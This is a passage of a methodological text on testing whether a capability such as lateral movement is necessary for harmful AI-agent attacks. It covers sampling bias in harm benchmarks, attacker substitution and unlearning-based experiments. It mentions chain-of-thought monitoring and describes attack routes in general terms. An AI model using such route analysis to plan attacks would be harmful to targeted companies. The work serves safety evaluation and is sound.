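Threat analysts can sometimes know that a step is necessary for every attack of a certain kind without listing the attacks. Suppose a company keeps its payment records on a computer that accepts connections only from one other computer, in the accounts department. An outsider who wants to alter the records over the network must first reach the accounts computer and then cross to the one with the records, a step called lateral movement. There may be thousands of ways to reach the accounts computer, including some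 that nobody has invented yet, but the attacker must still make the same crossing afterward.

Her argument now depends on premises that could be false. A maintenance contractor might have a separate connection to the computer with the records, or an employee might be able to sit down at it and use it directly. The conclusion also covers only attacks that alter the records over the network, so it doesn't apply to the telephone call. But instead of an endless list of routes, she has a short list of premises that somebody can check by inspecting the network and the room.

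*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument of this kind, based on the design of today's language models. It argues that a model with the usual architecture must write out some of its reasoning to complete a sufficiently hard task. The argument therefore does not cover harmful tasks that are easy.

A good way to judge an argument from mechanism is to ask what would stop an actor who lacked the capability. In the network example, the computer with the records would refuse the connection. DeepMind answered that ordinary supervision would stop an AI that lacked exceptional stealth, but how well supervision works depends on who does it and how much they have to review. DeepMind also listed several reasons supervision might work less well on AI systems than on employees, including the speed of AI systems and the volume of code they can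 produce.

If the mechanism is sound, the evaluator's 24 successes add very little to it. Suppose that before any testing the analyst is 90% confident that C is necessary, and that she expects 99% of successes to show C even if it isn't. Dion's formula then gives:

P(N | 24 successes with C) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁴) = 0.92

Her confidence rises by only two percentage points, so nearly all of it comes from the analysis and not from the tests.

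Test results can still overturn the analysis. If the model alters the payment records over the network without lateral movement, one of the premises must be false, and the transcript may show which. The analyst might find that the computer that stored the records also accepted connections from an old printer server that was missing from the network diagram.

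## What counts as the population of harmful routes

The claim that attackers need lateral movement would be false at the company with the forgotten printer server, but it could still be true at a company without such a server. So "every harmful success requires C" is neither true nor false until we specify the harm, who is trying to cause it, their resources, the target, the target's defenses, and the time of the attempt.

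In the network example, an outsider who wants to alter the payment records over the network needs lateral movement. Changing any one of the six conditions can remove that need.

| Condition | As stated | A change that makes lateral movement unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | altering the payment records | diverting a payment by any means, including a telephone call |
| Actor | an outsider | an employee who edits the records as part of her job |
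| Resources | a computer and standard hacking tools | enough money to bribe that employee |
| Target | a company with a separate computer for its records | a small firm that keeps everything on one computer |
| Defences | the records computer accepts connections only from the accounts computer | it accepts connections from the internet |
| Period | this year | next year, after the company moves its records to a website with a password |

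An evaluator reports that all 24 successes used lateral movement, and a threat analyst objects that a criminal could phone an employee instead. Both may be right, because they are talking about different sets of routes.

### The domain of a claim

In *Theory*, another chapter of his book, Dul defines a theory's theoretical domain as the set of cases in which the theory should hold. To find the domain, he recommends a thought experiment in which the researcher tries to imagine the outcome occurring without the condition. His example is the hypothesis that a person must understand English to read his book. Someone could read a translation, so he narrows the domain to people who read the original version. The researcher keeps looking for exceptions and narrowing the domain until the hypothesis virtually always holds within it.

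An evaluator could respond to the telephone call by limiting her claim to attacks over a network, and to the dishonest employee by limiting it to outsiders. This is legitimate if she states the limits, but each one makes the claim easier to satisfy and less useful. With enough limits, the claim would cover only "routes that use lateral movement", which would make it trivially true and worthless. Dul expects an attractive theory to hold in a broad set of contexts. For a safeguard, it makes sense to ask whether the person relying on the claim can safely ignore the excluded routes, since a company could still lose $50,000 to a telephone call outside the claim's limits.

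Dul's *Glossary* distinguishes two kinds of generalization. Statistical generalization extends a result from a sample to the population it came from, while analytical generalization uses theoretical reasoning to extend the result to a wider part of the domain. A random sample from a catalogue of 5,000 tasks supports a statistical generalization to the catalogue. The evaluator needs an analytical generalization to extend the result from the catalogue to attacks on real companies, and how far she has to extend it depends on how she defined the population.

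### Four definitions of the population

The table compares four possible definitions.

| Population | How to sample from it | What it would mean if every success used C |
|---|---|---|
| Routes in recorded incidents | draw records at random from an archive | attacks like those on record usually involve C |
| Routes composed from a catalogue of techniques | combine techniques at random and discard combinations that cannot work | most workable combinations of known techniques include C |
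| Routes that experts can describe | pool the descriptions of several experts and draw from the pool | most workable routes the experts thought of include C |
| All routes feasible under stated conditions | impossible, because nobody has a list | the tests did not refute the claim |

In the first three rows, the evaluator could replace "usually" or "most" with "always" or "all" only if she tested every route on the list and at least one attempt at each succeeded.

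### Routes in recorded incidents

In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) built harmful tasks from US court cases to test how far AI agents that run commands and manage files would help a malicious user. They used real cases because they thought invented scenarios did not reflect the complexity of real crimes. They searched a public database of more than 10 million court records for opinions (the texts in which courts explain their decisions) that concerned 450 sections of the federal criminal code. A language model summarized what each defendant had done. Song and Qi then kept the crimes in which a computer would have been instrumental and the defendant would have had time to use one. Another model rewrote these crimes as neutral instructions, and three models checked that each instruction still described the same illegal actions.

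| Stage | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Opinions found | 5,770 |
| Crimes a computer could have helped with | 2,296 |
| Rewritten as instructions | 978 |
| Passed the check | 836 |
| Kept for evaluation | 300 |

Song and Qi do not explain why they rewrote only 978 of the 2,296 cases. If they picked those cases at random, the omissions matter little, but if the rewriting model refused the most serious crimes, the suite would be milder than the court record. They also did not set out to study necessity. Their scores measure how often agents refuse and how much help the agents give, and a language model simulates the results of the agents' actions.

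An evaluator who wanted to study necessity could still use the 836 tasks as a sampling frame. A finding that every success used C would then apply to computer-assisted federal crimes that ended in a written opinion. That leaves out many harms:

- crimes that the victim never noticed or never reported
- crimes whose perpetrator the police could not identify, or who lives where US courts cannot reach him
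- cases that prosecutors dropped, or that ended in a guilty plea without a written opinion
- crimes under state law or other parts of federal law
- harmful acts that are legal
- harms that nobody has yet caused

Some of these gaps would bias a finding about C. Lateral movement leaves traces on several computers, so it may make an attacker easier to catch. Suppose criminals commit 10,000 successful attacks with lateral movement and 10,000 without it, and courts convict the attacker in 20% of the first group but only 2% of the second. The archive then contains 2,000 attacks with lateral movement and 200 without. A random sample of 24 attacks from the archive has about a 10% chance of including only attacks with lateral movement, even though half of all the attacks didn't use it. The chance would be about 1 in 17 million for a random sample of 24 from all 20,000 attacks.

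Company records also have gaps. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected from a larger number because they had enough detail to classify the activity. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used the AI model for lateral movement. The other attacks may still have needed lateral movement, since an attacker can ask a model to write malware and then move through the network himself. The records show what people asked the model to do, so they are weak evidence of which capabilities an AI system working alone would need. The attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues selected also came largely from recorded incidents.

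### Routes composed from a catalogue

An evaluator can find routes beyond those in past incidents by combining known techniques in new ways. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The techniques are grouped under tactics, which are short-term goals such as gaining access to a network. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition for company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques.

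If a route needs one technique for each of six goals, and each goal has 15 possible techniques, there are 15⁶, or about 11 million, possible routes. Most would probably fail, for instance because one step needs a Windows computer and the next needs a Mac. The evaluator could draw combinations at random and have a specialist discard the incoherent ones. Attack Flow, a tool that appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, could help the specialist see which techniques fit together, because it helps defenders link the evidence from an incident into a sequence.

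The rule for combining techniques into routes can determine the result in advance. If an evaluator takes one technique from every tactic in the catalogue, every route will include lateral movement, because it is one of those tactics. To learn anything about whether attackers need a tactic, she would have to allow routes that skip it.

Strom and colleagues state that the catalogue is "not an exhaustive enumeration of attack vectors against software". It focuses on outsiders who break into computer networks. Its entries come mostly from publicly reported incidents, but the vast majority of incidents that defenders discover never become public. MITRE also accepts some techniques that security researchers have published but nobody has seen criminals use, so the catalogue covers somewhat more than recorded incidents.

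A list of tactics can omit a whole kind of harm for years. Until 2019, MITRE's tactics mainly covered the theft of information and had no category for attacks that disrupt systems or alter data. MITRE added one partly because of attacks that manipulated financial transactions. An evaluator who built routes from the earlier edition would have had no final step for altering a company's payment records.

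### Routes that experts can describe

Experts can also describe routes that nobody has used. An evaluator might ask 20 specialists to separately list every way they can think of to divert a company's payments. She could then merge the duplicates and test either a sample of the combined list or every route on it.

The list depends on whom she asks. Twenty network specialists may not think of the telephone call, which a fraud investigator might write down first. Experts may also leave out a route they consider too dangerous to describe, or include one that would not work. A proposed route that avoids C therefore refutes the claim only if somebody can show that it is feasible.

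If every workable route on the list includes C, that finding partly reflects who the experts are. Twenty people with similar training who find no way around C provide less evidence than twenty from different fields, for the same reason that near-copies of an attack provide less evidence than different attacks.

### All feasible routes

A regulator who wants to prevent a harm by withholding C needs a claim about every feasible route to that harm, including routes nobody has recorded or imagined. Nuclear engineers use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about what an analysis has left out of such a set. The evaluator cannot sample from the full set of routes, but she can state what makes a route belong to it.

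Anyone defining the population of harmful routes has to begin by defining "feasible." An outsider could guess a 30-character password on the first try, so if every conceivable success counts, hardly any capability is necessary for anything. A usable definition sets limits, such as at least a 1% chance of success within 30 days for less than $100,000. Mahoney and Goertz's rule about negative cases needs a similar limit, because it depends on whether the outcome was possible.

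Any counterexample within these limits refutes the claim, whatever its source. Successes with C cannot establish the claim, so the evaluator needs an argument from mechanism, like the one about the computer that refuses connections, with the six conditions as premises.

### Tasks, families and damage

People who agree on the population can still report different shares of exceptions, depending on what they count. Suppose an archive contains 100 successful attacks of four kinds.

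| Route family | Attacks | Loss per attack | Total loss | Uses C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 80 | $10,000 | $0.8 million | yes |
| Software flaw | 15 | $80,000 | $1.2 million | yes |
| Telephone call | 4 | $1 million | $4 million | no |
| Dishonest employee | 1 | $2 million | $2 million | no |

Routes that don't use C account for 5% of attacks, 50% of route families and 75% of the damage. An evaluator who turned each attack into a task would correctly report that 95% of successes involved C. But someone relying on that figure might not realize that attackers who never used C took most of the money.

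Real crime figures differ as sharply between complaints and losses. IC3 (2026), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals send deceptive messages or disguise who they are, made up 19% of the complaints. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) puts the losses from them at $215 million, about 1% of the total. Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints, but IC3 puts its losses at $8.6 billion, or 41%. Classification may explain part of the gap, since a deceptive message can be the first step of a fraud that the FBI counts under another heading.

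The accounts that Guru and colleagues studied show a similar difference. Lateral movement accounted for only 0.7% of the actions they observed, but the people who used the model for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. It distinguished high-risk actors better than any other technique. The score is Anthropic's own and combines the actor's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible consequences.

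A strict necessity claim does not depend on any of these weights. It is false for the 100 attacks because five of them did not use C, and a single such attack with a loss of $10 would be enough to make it false. Weights do matter for estimating how much harm a safeguard would prevent. But the 25% of damage that involved C is a good estimate of what withholding C would prevent only if the attackers who used C would give up without it.

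### Substitution after a safeguard

Attackers who lose their usual route may take another. Suppose 100 criminals could each alter a different company's payment records in one of two ways. Breaking in over the network requires C and costs $10,000. Placing an accomplice in the accounts department doesn't require C but costs $40,000. Sixty of the criminals would each gain $30,000 from a successful attack, and the other 40, who have picked larger companies, would each gain $100,000.

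While C is available, all 100 criminals choose the network because it is cheaper. If developers withhold C and nobody can get it elsewhere, the 60 with small targets give up, since an accomplice would cost more than they could gain. The other 40 pay for an accomplice and still make $60,000 each.

| | C available | C withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks over the network | 100 | 0 |
| Attacks through an accomplice | 0 | 40 |
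| Total taken from companies | $5.8 million | $4 million |
| Share of successful attacks without C | 0% | 100% |

Before the safeguard, a complete and accurate record of the attacks would show C in all 100. But the record describes what criminals did when they could use C, and the developers need to know what criminals would do without it.

The safeguard was still useful, since it prevented 60% of the attacks and 31% of the losses. A capability can be worth withholding even if it isn't necessary. But it would be a mistake to expect the safeguard to prevent everything, and to stop checking new employees because no recorded attack had involved an accomplice.

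A catalogue based on incidents has the same blind spot. Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE's reliance on real incidents excludes theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use "due to difficulty of use or low utility". This is sensible for defenders with limited time, but a technique may be of little use only because an easier one exists, and it can become worth using once a safeguard removes the easier one. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way when AI changes the resources needed for different stages of an attack.

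Experts can help by describing routes that are currently too expensive to use. In *Theory*, Dul recommends asking why nothing else could compensate for the absence of the condition, which should bring out substitutes such as an accomplice. The evaluator can also rerun the solved tasks with C blocked, which forces the model to look for its next-best route. However, the model can find only routes that the tasks allow, so it cannot hire an accomplice inside an isolated test system.

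### Why a claim needs a date

The population can also change when nobody has withheld anything. A stronger model may complete routes where earlier models failed. New tools can bring a route within the stated limits, as voice-imitation software might do for the telephone call. As in the payment example, an added route can make C unnecessary. New defences can close the routes that avoided C, but they can also open routes, as when a company installs a remote-access system for its security staff.

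MITRE's catalogue gives some idea of the pace. It had 96 techniques when MITRE published it in 2015, and MITRE listed 222 for company networks in April 2026 and 227 in October. The October edition added techniques that rely on AI and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. When Guru and colleagues classified their 832 accounts using an earlier edition, they found no entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack by itself, although this ability distinguished the most dangerous attacker they studied.

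A catalogue can change even when attackers' behaviour does not. In April, for example, MITRE split one tactic into two, which would alter any count by tactic. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. An evaluator who compares two dates should therefore use the same categories and methods for both.

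A regulator who relies in 2027 on a claim such as "no feasible route avoided C in September 2026" needs to know whether a route that avoids C has since become feasible. The claim should therefore come with a date and a list of events that would call for a new check.

### A statement of scope for the example

Suppose the evaluator drew the 60 tasks at random from the catalogue of 5,000, that C is lateral movement, and that every task in the catalogue asks for payment records to be altered on a simulated company network. She could report the result like this:

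In September 2026, the evaluator ran one AI model once on each of 60 tasks drawn at random from a catalogue of 5,000. In each task, the model worked alone as an outsider, with standard hacking tools, no money and a limit of eight hours, and tried to alter payment records on a simulated company network with the defences listed in the appendix. It succeeded at 24 tasks and used lateral movement in all 24. With 95% confidence, the model would use no lateral movement in at most 11.7% of the catalogue tasks it would solve in one attempt. This figure is a share of tasks, not of kinds of attack or financial losses. The catalogue contains no attacks by employees, by telephone or with human help. The evaluator did not block lateral movement, so the result does not show what this model or a human attacker would do without it. She should repeat the test when a stronger model or a new attack tool appears,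 or when the listed defences change.

If the tasks came from a colleague's server instead, she would have to say so and delete the sentence with the 11.7%.

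## How the choice of tasks can build the finding into the suite

Even without the 11.7% bound, 24 successes on tasks from a colleague's server may be some evidence about the harm, depending on whether a task's chance of reaching the server was related to C. If her colleague kept whichever tasks took up the least disk space, his selection may have been unrelated to C, and the tasks could be nearly as good as a random sample. But if he was choosing tasks for a course on lateral movement, he kept them because they involved C, so the successes reflect his selection more than they reflect the harm.

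### Choosing successes by way of the condition

Selecting on the condition means choosing cases based on whether the supposed condition is present. Dion defends selecting on the outcome, but he warns against selecting on the condition when testing whether it is necessary. A researcher who looked for revolutions only among state crises would miss any revolution that happened without a crisis.

The bias can arise even if the researcher starts from revolutions. If she believes that revolutions need a charismatic leader, any rule for picking revolutions that is related to whether they had one will bias her test.

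Dion uses Skocpol's book to show how subtle this can be. Skocpol acknowledged that her revolutions were not a random sample. Studying China had left her deeply sceptical of existing theories of revolution and more determined to study how class and state structures interact. She then turned to France as part of a general study of political development in Western Europe, and Dion points out that the literature on that subject tends to emphasise state crises. Someone who finds revolutions by reading about state crises is unlikely to come across one that happened without a crisis, even if she never consciously chooses cases because they had one.

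An evaluator could make Skocpol's mistake by creating a task from each attack in the incident reports of a company that investigates network break-ins. Most of the attacks would probably involve lateral movement, because that is what victims hire such a company to investigate. A victim of telephone fraud would more likely call the bank, so telephone fraud would probably not become a task.

### How benchmark developers choose tasks

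Bean and colleagues, who distinguish the four ways of sampling tasks, also counted how often developers use each. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts checked those by hand, kept 445, and answered a standard set of questions about each.

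| Sampling method | Benchmarks that used it at all | Benchmarks that used only this method |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | 39.3% or 27.0% | 12.3% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The review gives two different totals for convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues report in their results that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which adds up to 39.3%, but in their recommendations they put the total at 27.0%.

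The other figures in the table suggest that the total for convenience sampling is 39.3%. The right-hand column adds up to 47.6%, so if every benchmark used at least one of the four methods, the other 52.4% used two or more. Those benchmarks contribute at least 2 × 52.4 = 104.8 percentage points to the middle column. Targeted, criterion and random sampling account for 83.2 of these points, so at least 21.6% of benchmarks must have combined convenience sampling with another method, which is consistent with the figure of 27.0%. If 27.0% were the total, only 14.7% would have combined it with another method, which is too few unless about 15 of the 445 benchmarks used none of the four methods. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported the total as about 39%.

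The benchmarks in the review measure many different abilities, so neither figure is an estimate for hazardous suites. Reasoning is the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks and alignment of 8.1%. The review also leaves out suites that companies release without peer review. The shares are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same paper often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.52.

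Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions can't test how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. If an evaluator found that no correct answer on such a benchmark required difficult arithmetic, that finding would be a result of the exam's ban on calculators.

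An evaluator can't tell from the name of a sampling method whether C affected the selection, so they have to find out how each task got into the suite. A convenience sample can be unrelated to C, as with the colleague who saved disk space. If the developer defines the task space as attacks on networks with several computers and picks ten tasks for each stage of such an attack, the resulting targeted sample depends on C entirely. Even a random sample is affected by how tasks were selected for the catalogue it was drawn from.

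### Filters that a hazardous task has to pass

Somebody first has to think of the task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a suite that tests whether AI agents will carry out malicious requests, contains only handwritten tasks because those generated by language models were poor and unrealistic. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the suite that pairs each risk task with a harmless counterpart, used a language model to propose scenarios, ten at a time, from design guides and examples that people had written. Both methods miss routes unfamiliar to the people or models involved. Developers may also leave out a route deliberately. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, favoured attacks in which AI was likely to help, which would tend to exclude routes that people already find easy.

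Developers also borrow tasks from one another, so an omission can spread. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents by government bodies from nine participants, including Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. For the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers found few public datasets to draw on. They took 148 of their 158 tasks from seven existing datasets, including 32 from AgentHarm, and only the ten from Kenya were new. If a capability appears in every success in both AgentHarm and the joint exercise, the second result partly repeats the first.

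The task must also fit in a sandbox, an isolated system where an agent can't do real damage. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 suites that test agent safety and found that most rely on sandboxed and constrained tests. AgentHarm includes only harms that an agent can do digitally, so it excludes routes that need somebody to enter a building or hand over cash.

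A sandbox can also block digital routes. AgentHarm's tools are short programs that imitate real services. In a task about buying a fake passport, the tool that searches the dark web returns two sites if the request contains the word "passport" and nothing otherwise. A model could not ask for a contact on a discussion forum unless the developers had written a program to imitate one. Li and colleagues conclude that the realism of the test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear.

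Automatic grading can fail an agent that completes a task by an unexpected route. The grader for the passport task checks four things: whether the agent called all three expected tools, called them in the expected order, wrote to the right address, and asked for the passport in the email. A model that already knew the forger's address could order the passport by writing to him directly, but it would fail at least the check for calling all three tools. An evaluator who counts only full marks as success would then record a failure, even though a success without web search is the kind of case that could show that searching isn't necessary.

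Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by grading consequences. Their program detects a leaked secret by checking whether it reached the receiving server, however the agent sent it. But this works only if the harm leaves a trace that a program can find soon after the attempt. It would miss an attack in which the agent misleads an employee into changing the payment details a month later.

Developers may also hold back tasks that are too dangerous to publish, though they have published little about how often they do. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out real names, addresses and places for ethical reasons. They also keep 30% of their tasks private, but to prevent them from getting into training data. Whether a task is held back as too dangerous could still easily depend on C. If C is a rare skill, many people could copy a route that doesn't require it, so a developer who knew of one would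 have an especially strong reason to keep it out of a public suite.

Finally, a task counts towards the 24 successes only if a model solves it, which excludes routes that current models can't carry out. Some developers apply a similar filter while building the suite. Feng and colleagues tried each risk task on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, and wanted to see it do the harm at least once. They kept other tasks only with a documented reason, so the suite favours harms that a weak model can do.

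These filters can have a large combined effect even if none of them is strict. If a route without C is 55% as likely as a route with C to pass each of the five, it is about one-twentieth (0.55⁵) as likely to pass them all.

The direction of the bias depends on C. Lateral movement is easy to test in a sandbox, because a few simulated computers are enough and a program can check which ones the agent reached. If C were the ability to persuade people by telephone, the sandbox would instead exclude routes that use C. A finding that every success depended on persuasion would then be more impressive, because the suite had favoured routes without it.

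### A suite whose tasks need several tools

AgentHarm illustrates how a design rule can produce a necessity finding. It has 110 base tasks, ten for each of 11 kinds of harm, and Andriushchenko and colleagues designed every one to require between two and eight different tools, with an average of about 3.5. An evaluator who reads the successful attempts might find that the agent coordinated several tools in all of them, and conclude that a model that cannot coordinate tools is safe to release.

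The finding is partly true by construction. The suite has no task that its developers expected an agent to finish with one tool, so harms that need only one, such as sending a single threatening message, could not appear among the successes. If a model found a shortcut, a grader like the one for the passport task would lower its score for the tools it skipped. Half of the suite's 440 task versions also include a hint that names the tool to call first.

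Andriushchenko and colleagues had good reasons for the rule. They wanted to know whether agents refuse harmful requests, and whether an agent tricked into complying can still do multi-step work. They don't claim that harm requires several tools.

The joint testing exercise built in tool use more directly. Seah and colleagues rewrote the tasks that came from chatbot tests so that an agent would need a tool, turning questions about how to do something into instructions to do it. For some of the original questions, a written answer may have been all a criminal needed to cause the harm, but an agent that only gave advice would not have completed the rewritten task.

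An evaluator could still use AgentHarm to study a capability that its rules don't require, but she would have to check the graders one by one. For example, many of the tasks don't involve persuasive writing, but where a task calls for a phishing email, the grader may check that the email is plausible and personalised, which would make persuasive writing a requirement of that task.

One remedy is to count only successes on tasks that an agent could have solved, and received full marks for, without C. Suppose 18 of the evaluator's 24 successes were on tasks that require C, either because of how the sandbox works or because the grader checks for it. The agent had a choice in only the other six. If those six were random draws from all the successes in which the agent had a choice, the upper bound on the share without C would be 39%, and it would apply only to successes of that kind. The evaluator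 should decide which tasks require C before she reads the transcripts, so that they don't influence her.

### A scoring rule that requires the capability

Even if a suite contains counterexamples, its scoring can exclude them. Feng and colleagues score only the risk tasks whose twins the agent completed in all four attempts, to measure how safely a competent agent behaves. Otherwise, an agent that can't install packages at all would look safe because it never installs a malicious one.

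But suppose an evaluator used the same scores to study whether an agent must be able to do the ordinary work to do the harm. A counterexample would be a task in which the agent did the harm but failed the twin. The scoring rule excludes every such task, so the evaluator would find the ability necessary whether or not it is.

Feng and colleagues apply the rule separately to each combination of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it its tools. All 212 risk tasks therefore remain in the suite, but how many of them count depends on the combination. The table compares two models in the same harness, Claude Code.

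| Model | Twins completed in all four attempts | Risk tasks excluded | Share of remaining tasks in which the agent did the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 17 | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 51.9% | 102 | 95.5% |

The rule removes nearly half of the tasks for the weaker model, which is more likely to do harm without being able to do the ordinary work. When building the suite, Feng and colleagues also preferred pairs in which the harm and the capability occurred together. They tried out each pair on Qwen3.5-4B and wanted it to complete the twin as well as do the harm.

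The agents attempted the excluded risk tasks too, so an analyst with the full records could look for harms among them. She should treat any she finds as leads, not refutations. Feng and colleagues note that when an agent does the harm but fails the twin, it may have refused a harmless request, or the twin may have been harder or graded differently. The agent may also have failed the twin by chance. An agent that completes a twin 90% of the time has only a 66% chance of completing it four times in a row, so the rule would exclude about a third of such tasks even though the agent has the capability. To establish a counterexample, the analyst would have to confirm from the transcript that the agent did the harm without C.

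### How far selection can move the numbers

Let p be the share of all successful routes that avoid C. Let r be the chance that one of these routes is among the evaluator's successes, divided by the same chance for a route with C. If r is 1, C makes no difference to selection, and if r is 1/20, a route without C is one-twentieth as likely to be included as a route with it.

Suppose there are 1,000 successful routes, of which 300 avoid C, so p is 30%. If a route with C has a 20% chance of getting in and a route without C has a 1% chance, the evaluator can expect about 140 routes with C and three without. The share without C falls from 30% to 3/143, or about 2.1%. In general:

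share without C after selection = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

The chance that all 24 successes show C is then (1 − 0.021)²⁴, or about 0.60. Under equal inclusion, it would be 0.7²⁴, or about 0.0002. Unequal inclusion therefore makes this result more likely than not, even though 30% of the successful routes avoid C.

This also weakens Dion's calculation. Someone who starts out 50% confident in necessity and 50% confident in the alternative that 30% of successes avoid C would be more than 99.9% sure of necessity after 24 fair draws. With r at 1/20, the same 24 successes would raise her confidence only to 62%.

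The evaluator can correct the 11.7% bound in the same way. That figure limits the share without C among routes that got through the selection, and she wants the share among all successful routes. Solving the formula for p, with b as the original bound, gives:

corrected bound = b / [b + r(1 − b)]

For r = 1/5, this is 0.117 / (0.117 + 0.2 × 0.883), or about 40%. The calculation still treats the 24 successes as separate random draws once the selection has happened.

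| r | Chance that all 24 show C if 30% of routes avoid it | 95% upper bound on the share without C | Successes needed for a bound of 11.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 11.7% | 24 |
| 1/2 | 0.009 | 21% | 47 |
| 1/5 | 0.14 | 40% | 115 |
| 1/20 | 0.60 | 73% | 453 |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | no number is enough |

With r at 1/20, the evaluator could see C in all 24 successes even if almost three-quarters of successful routes did not use it. Near-copies among the tasks raise the bound on that share. If the 24 successes count as only about five separate observations, the bound is 45% before adjusting for r and 80% when r is 1/5.

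More successes help as long as r is above zero, because a few routes without C will eventually pass the selection. But when r is 1/20, the evaluator needs almost 19 times as many successes as she would in a fair sample. If the selection favours routes without C, the correction lowers the bound, to about 6% with r = 2, as might happen if C were persuasion by telephone.

The 24 successes contain no information about r, so the evaluator has to judge it from how the suite was put together. She can first ask how small r would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a regulator will accept exceptions in up to 20% of successful routes, the loosest limit that Dul cites. The bound stays below 20% only if r is at least 0.53. If five filters each let through routes without C 88% as often as routes with C, r falls just below 0.53. The regulator would therefore need to be confident that selection was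 close to even, which is hard to believe of a suite that a colleague assembled for a course on network attacks.

A record of rejected tasks would let the evaluator estimate r instead of guessing it. Suppose the colleague listed all 95 tasks he considered. Seventy-five seemed to need C, and he kept 57 of them (76%). The other 20 seemed solvable without it, and he kept three (15%). He might have rejected most of the 20 because they involved telephone calls he could not simulate. The ratio of 15% to 76% puts r at about 1/5, so the evaluator should report a bound of about 40%.

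Even this estimate may be too high. The list includes only tasks the colleague thought of, and a specialist in networks probably thinks of more routes with lateral movement than without it. The list also doesn't account for which tasks the model went on to solve. If the three tasks that seemed solvable without C were among the 36 that the model failed, r for this set of successes could be well below 1/5.

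## How to look for harmful routes that do without the capability

If the colleague's choices kept every route without C off the server, the evaluator won't find one by running the same 60 tasks again, so she has to look elsewhere. She doesn't need a representative sample to refute the claim, but she needs a search that would probably find such a route if one exists. The table compares four ways to search.

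| Test | What a success without C shows | What finding none leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block C and repeat the solved tasks | the model did not need C for that task | routes outside those tasks |
| Run systems that lack C | the harm is possible without C | whether the systems were too weak to succeed by any route |
| Pay experts to design tasks solvable without C | at least one workable route avoids C | routes the experts missed |
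| Use tasks from another source, and later models | the first suite or model gave too narrow a picture | routes that both sources exclude, and models that do not exist yet |

### Removing the capability

ERIM's *Chapter 3 Data*, another guide to Dul's method, contrasts two kinds of experiment. An ordinary randomized trial starts with cases that have neither the treatment nor the outcome and gives the treatment to half of them. In the guide's invented example, 20 of 50 treated cases develop the outcome, and so do 10 of 50 untreated ones. The treatment helps, but it isn't necessary, because ten cases developed the outcome without it. A necessity experiment starts with cases that have both the condition and the outcome, and takes the condition away.

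The evaluator can apply this by rerunning her 24 solved tasks, 12 with C blocked and 12 unchanged. By Dul's standard, the result supports necessity if every blocked task fails and at least some unchanged tasks still succeed. If all the unchanged tasks fail too, something else has gone wrong, such as a server crash, and she has learned nothing about C.

Suppose that nine of the 12 unchanged reruns succeed and all 12 blocked reruns fail. If blocking made no difference, chance would produce this split only about once in 6,000 times, so losing C clearly reduced the model's success rate. But 12 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 22% without C. The evaluator can lower that upper bound with more trials, because she can reset a simulated network and run the same task with and without C as often as she likes. If 59 blocked attempts at one task all fail, it falls to 5% for that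 task.

How she blocks C affects what a failure means. She could change the simulated network so that no computer accepts connections from another. Any task whose payment records can be reached only through the accounts computer would then be impossible, and she could predict the failure without running the model.

She could also try to remove the skill through machine unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) argues that existing methods suppress capabilities without removing them, since a few steps of fine-tuning (brief additional training) can bring them back. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a capability as extremely hard to remove once a model has it. If some of C remains, a blocked run may succeed by using it, and an evaluator who assumed C was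 gone would report a false counterexample. She should check the blocked transcripts for C as carefully as she checked the originals.

Unlearning can also remove too much. *PreUnlearn* (2026) studies how unlearning one body of knowledge affects other knowledge, in the same field and in distant ones, and whether developers can predict the damage. If unlearning lateral movement also makes the model worse at guessing passwords, the model may fail on a route that doesn't need C, and C will look more necessary than it is. To check for this, the evaluator can test the original and altered models on the same harmless exercises in related skills.

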